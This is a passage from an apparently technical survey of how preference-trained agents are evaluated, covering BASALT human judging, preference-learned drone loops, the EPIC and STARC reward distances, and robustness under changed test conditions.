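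These ratings describe an agent only relative to the others in the same pool, so they can't be compared from one year to the next. One remedy is to keep the old videos and rate new agents against them. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) provides 3,049 comparisons from the 2022 contest for this purpose. They cover 17 agents, including two of the paper's authors playing as human experts. The humans had normalised ratings of 2.43 and 2.17, the winning program 0.73, a cloned policy −0.32 and a random one −1.35. Including the humans and the random policy gives the scale two fixed points, much like the references in a normalised score.

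The 65 paid judges spent 273 hours on comparisons, or more than five minutes on each. The original plan, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), estimated that human evaluation would cost about $100 per submission, so it reserved paid judges for the end. Until then, a public leaderboard ranked submissions by volunteers' votes, but it had too few votes, and its order turned out completely different from the final one.

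More judges don't make up for too few episodes. The 2022 data contain about 90 comparisons per agent and task, but the benchmark prescribes only 11 test seeds per task. If each agent had one video per seed, each video appeared in about eight comparisons. TrueSkill treats every verdict as new evidence, so its uncertainty estimate shrinks even though the judges are looking at the same 11 attempts.

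Milani and colleagues also had the judges answer more specific questions. The winning program made waterfalls almost as often as the humans did, but chose poor locations and took poor photographs. The answers can also help identify careless judging, because a random agent achieves so little that it should do badly on every question except the one about causing least harm.

The 2021 contest also showed that a reward model can predict preferences well without being useful. The third-placed team trained one that picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training on it brought no visible improvement, and the team left it out. A script, rather than people, had ranked the clips, placing human clips above the agent's, the agent's above a random policy's, and later clips above earlier ones. A model can get most of these comparisons right by recognising who is playing.

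### When the judge is also the teacher

A human score is most convincing when the judges had no part in the training. If the people who taught an agent also grade it, they may miss the same faults they missed during training. Even independent judges share some of the teachers' limits when they watch the same kind of video.

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, trained a small drone to fly continuous vertical loops. One person compared pairs of simulated flights and gave 1,000 usable answers. Training and labelling together took nearly five hours. Because the researchers had no true reward for choosing a checkpoint, they let the same person choose it. The chosen policy flew the loops in simulation and on a real 220-gram drone, which is good evidence that it learned the manoeuvre. It is harder to say how well it flew them, because the person who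 chose the policy had also defined what good flying meant.

The same person had written a reward function for the loop, which rewards speed along a circle and penalises jerky commands and leaving the circle's plane. Merk and colleagues found that, excluding ties, the function matched its designer's preference on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%, where chance would give 50%. They conclude that hand-written rewards miss qualities such as smoothness and timing.

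That is plausible, but the problem is probably smaller than the figure suggests. The method chooses some pairs because its reward models disagree on them, and these are likely to be close calls. The clips lasted only 1.25 seconds. Nobody measured how often the annotator would give the same answer twice, so some of the disagreement may come from the annotator's own inconsistency.

In the study's headline result, the new method used 1,000 scripted answers and reached 88.4% of the score of an agent trained on the hand-written reward, against 55.2% for an older preference method. The researchers used that same reward to generate the scripted answers and to score the agents, so the comparison shows that the method recovers a hidden reward well. It can't show that people would like the flying, because the reward's designer disagreed with it on almost four pairs in ten. The scores are also the best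 evaluations during training, averaged over only three runs.

Merk and colleagues point out that a viewer can see a drone's path but can't judge its energy use or rotation rates, and that a manoeuvre may look different from another angle. Adding judges who all watch from the same camera wouldn't help, but recorded measurements and a second viewpoint might.

### Comparing reward functions without training an agent

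Researchers can also test a reward model directly by comparing it with another reward function. In a benchmark, this can be the true reward. Where no true reward exists, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, suggest using a reward function fitted to a much larger set of human data. They measure the difference between the two functions with their EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance.

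Reward functions are difficult to compare because two that look quite different can have the same best policy. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, which gives each state s a value Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to a door in metres and γ is 1. The agent gains an extra point for each metre it moves towards the door and loses a point for each metre it moves away. By the time it reaches the door, the extra points add up to the starting distance whatever route it took, so they can't make a detour worthwhile. When rewards are discounted and episodes never end, the extra return also depends only on the starting state.

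EPIC removes these differences before it compares anything:

1. Choose a broad set of states and actions to average over, and a sample of transitions (state, action, next state) on which to compare the rewards.
2. Convert each reward function R to a standard form, in which S and S′ are randomly drawn states and A is a randomly drawn action:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr].$$

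3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over the sampled transitions. A correlation ignores scale, which takes care of doubling.
4. Convert it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

A world with two states, X and Y, illustrates the second step. The original reward is 1 for arriving in Y. The shaped version uses γ = 0.5, Φ(X) = 0 and Φ(Y) = 2.

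| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Y to X | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Y to Y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The raw columns have a correlation of 0.71, which would give a distance of 0.38. Standardising them reduces the distance to 0. The original reward here depends only on the state reached, and for such rewards the conversion just subtracts a constant. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut to compare true rewards with those computed by CLIP, a network that matches images to text.

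A small distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. If one policy is best for R and another is best for the learned reward R̂, the difference between their true returns is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R),$$

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K describes how well the sample covers what these policies do. If they make some transition ten times as often as it occurs in the sample, K must be at least 10. If the sample lacks the transition altogether, no K is large enough and the guarantee disappears.

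Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show what happens then. In a maze with a wall between the start and the goal, Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it pays more than the goal does. They calculated distances using transitions from a random policy, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two, then trained agents on each reward with nine seeds:

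| Reward used for training | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned by AIRL (states only) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Learned by AIRL (states and actions) | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

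On the expert's transitions, Mirage is indistinguishable from the true reward, yet an agent trained on it performs about as badly as any in the table. The expert never goes near the false goal, and the random policy seldom does. The mixture reaches it because it gets past the wall and then wanders. A new agent will go wherever the reward is highest, which may be somewhere no existing policy goes.

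In the AIRL rows, the policies trained alongside the rewards earned −5.4 and −5.1, as good as training on the true reward. New agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards earned −27.3 and −30.7. The imitator's high true return, which is what the ordinary test measures, therefore did not show that its reward could train other agents.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue in *STARC* that EPIC's guarantee scales with the size of the reward rather than the range of returns that policies can achieve. A reward can be huge on transitions that never happen, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. Their alternative accounts for the environment's dynamics, and a small STARC distance guarantees a small loss relative to the range of achievable returns. In thousands of small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward,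 compared with 0.78 for EPIC. Estimating this distance from samples is harder. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself was 0.90 when it should have been 0. The estimate for the reversed reward was 1.71 and the order of all the rewards was correct, so such estimates are better for ranking rewards than for certifying one.

We can't measure a learned reward's distance from the true reward without the true reward or a good stand-in. Gleave and colleagues suggest taking reward models trained with different methods or data and grouping those that agree, because they think a large group is more likely to be right. That seems reasonable if the models' errors are independent, but models trained on answers from the same people may well make the same mistakes.

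### Resemblance and changed conditions

Even when a true reward exists, the return doesn't measure everything people want from these agents. For example, it doesn't measure whether an imitator behaves like its demonstrator, and an imitator that scores higher may be behaving differently. In the Atari experiments, the human demonstrator lost at Pong by 8 points on average, while agents that learned from both demonstrations and preferences won by 19. Scores in Breakout depended heavily on whether the agent discovered how to tunnel behind the wall of bricks, which the demonstrations did not show.

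Hussenot and colleagues chose policies using the distance between the states that the agent and the demonstrator visit, which measures resemblance directly. In the 2021 BASALT competition, human judges compared agents on how human-like they looked, separately from how well they did the task, and KAIROS won both prizes. Much of its behaviour came from hand-written rules, so looking human doesn't prove that an agent learned from humans. Judging the two qualities separately makes such cases visible. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023), by the team that came second in 2022, describes both kinds of judgement as feeding into one match history, and a single rating based on that history can't be used to distinguish a skilful agent from a lifelike one.

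Return also measures an agent's performance only under the test conditions. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. While A is available, the agent always chooses it and gets a perfect score. If A becomes unreachable, the agent chooses C, the worst outcome for the user. Researchers have to change the test conditions to find such faults, for example by blocking the agent's usual route.

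A much smaller change can also ruin an agent's score. Ibarz and colleagues blanked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the agent's own games. In the games that relied most on demonstrations, the agent's score fell to zero.
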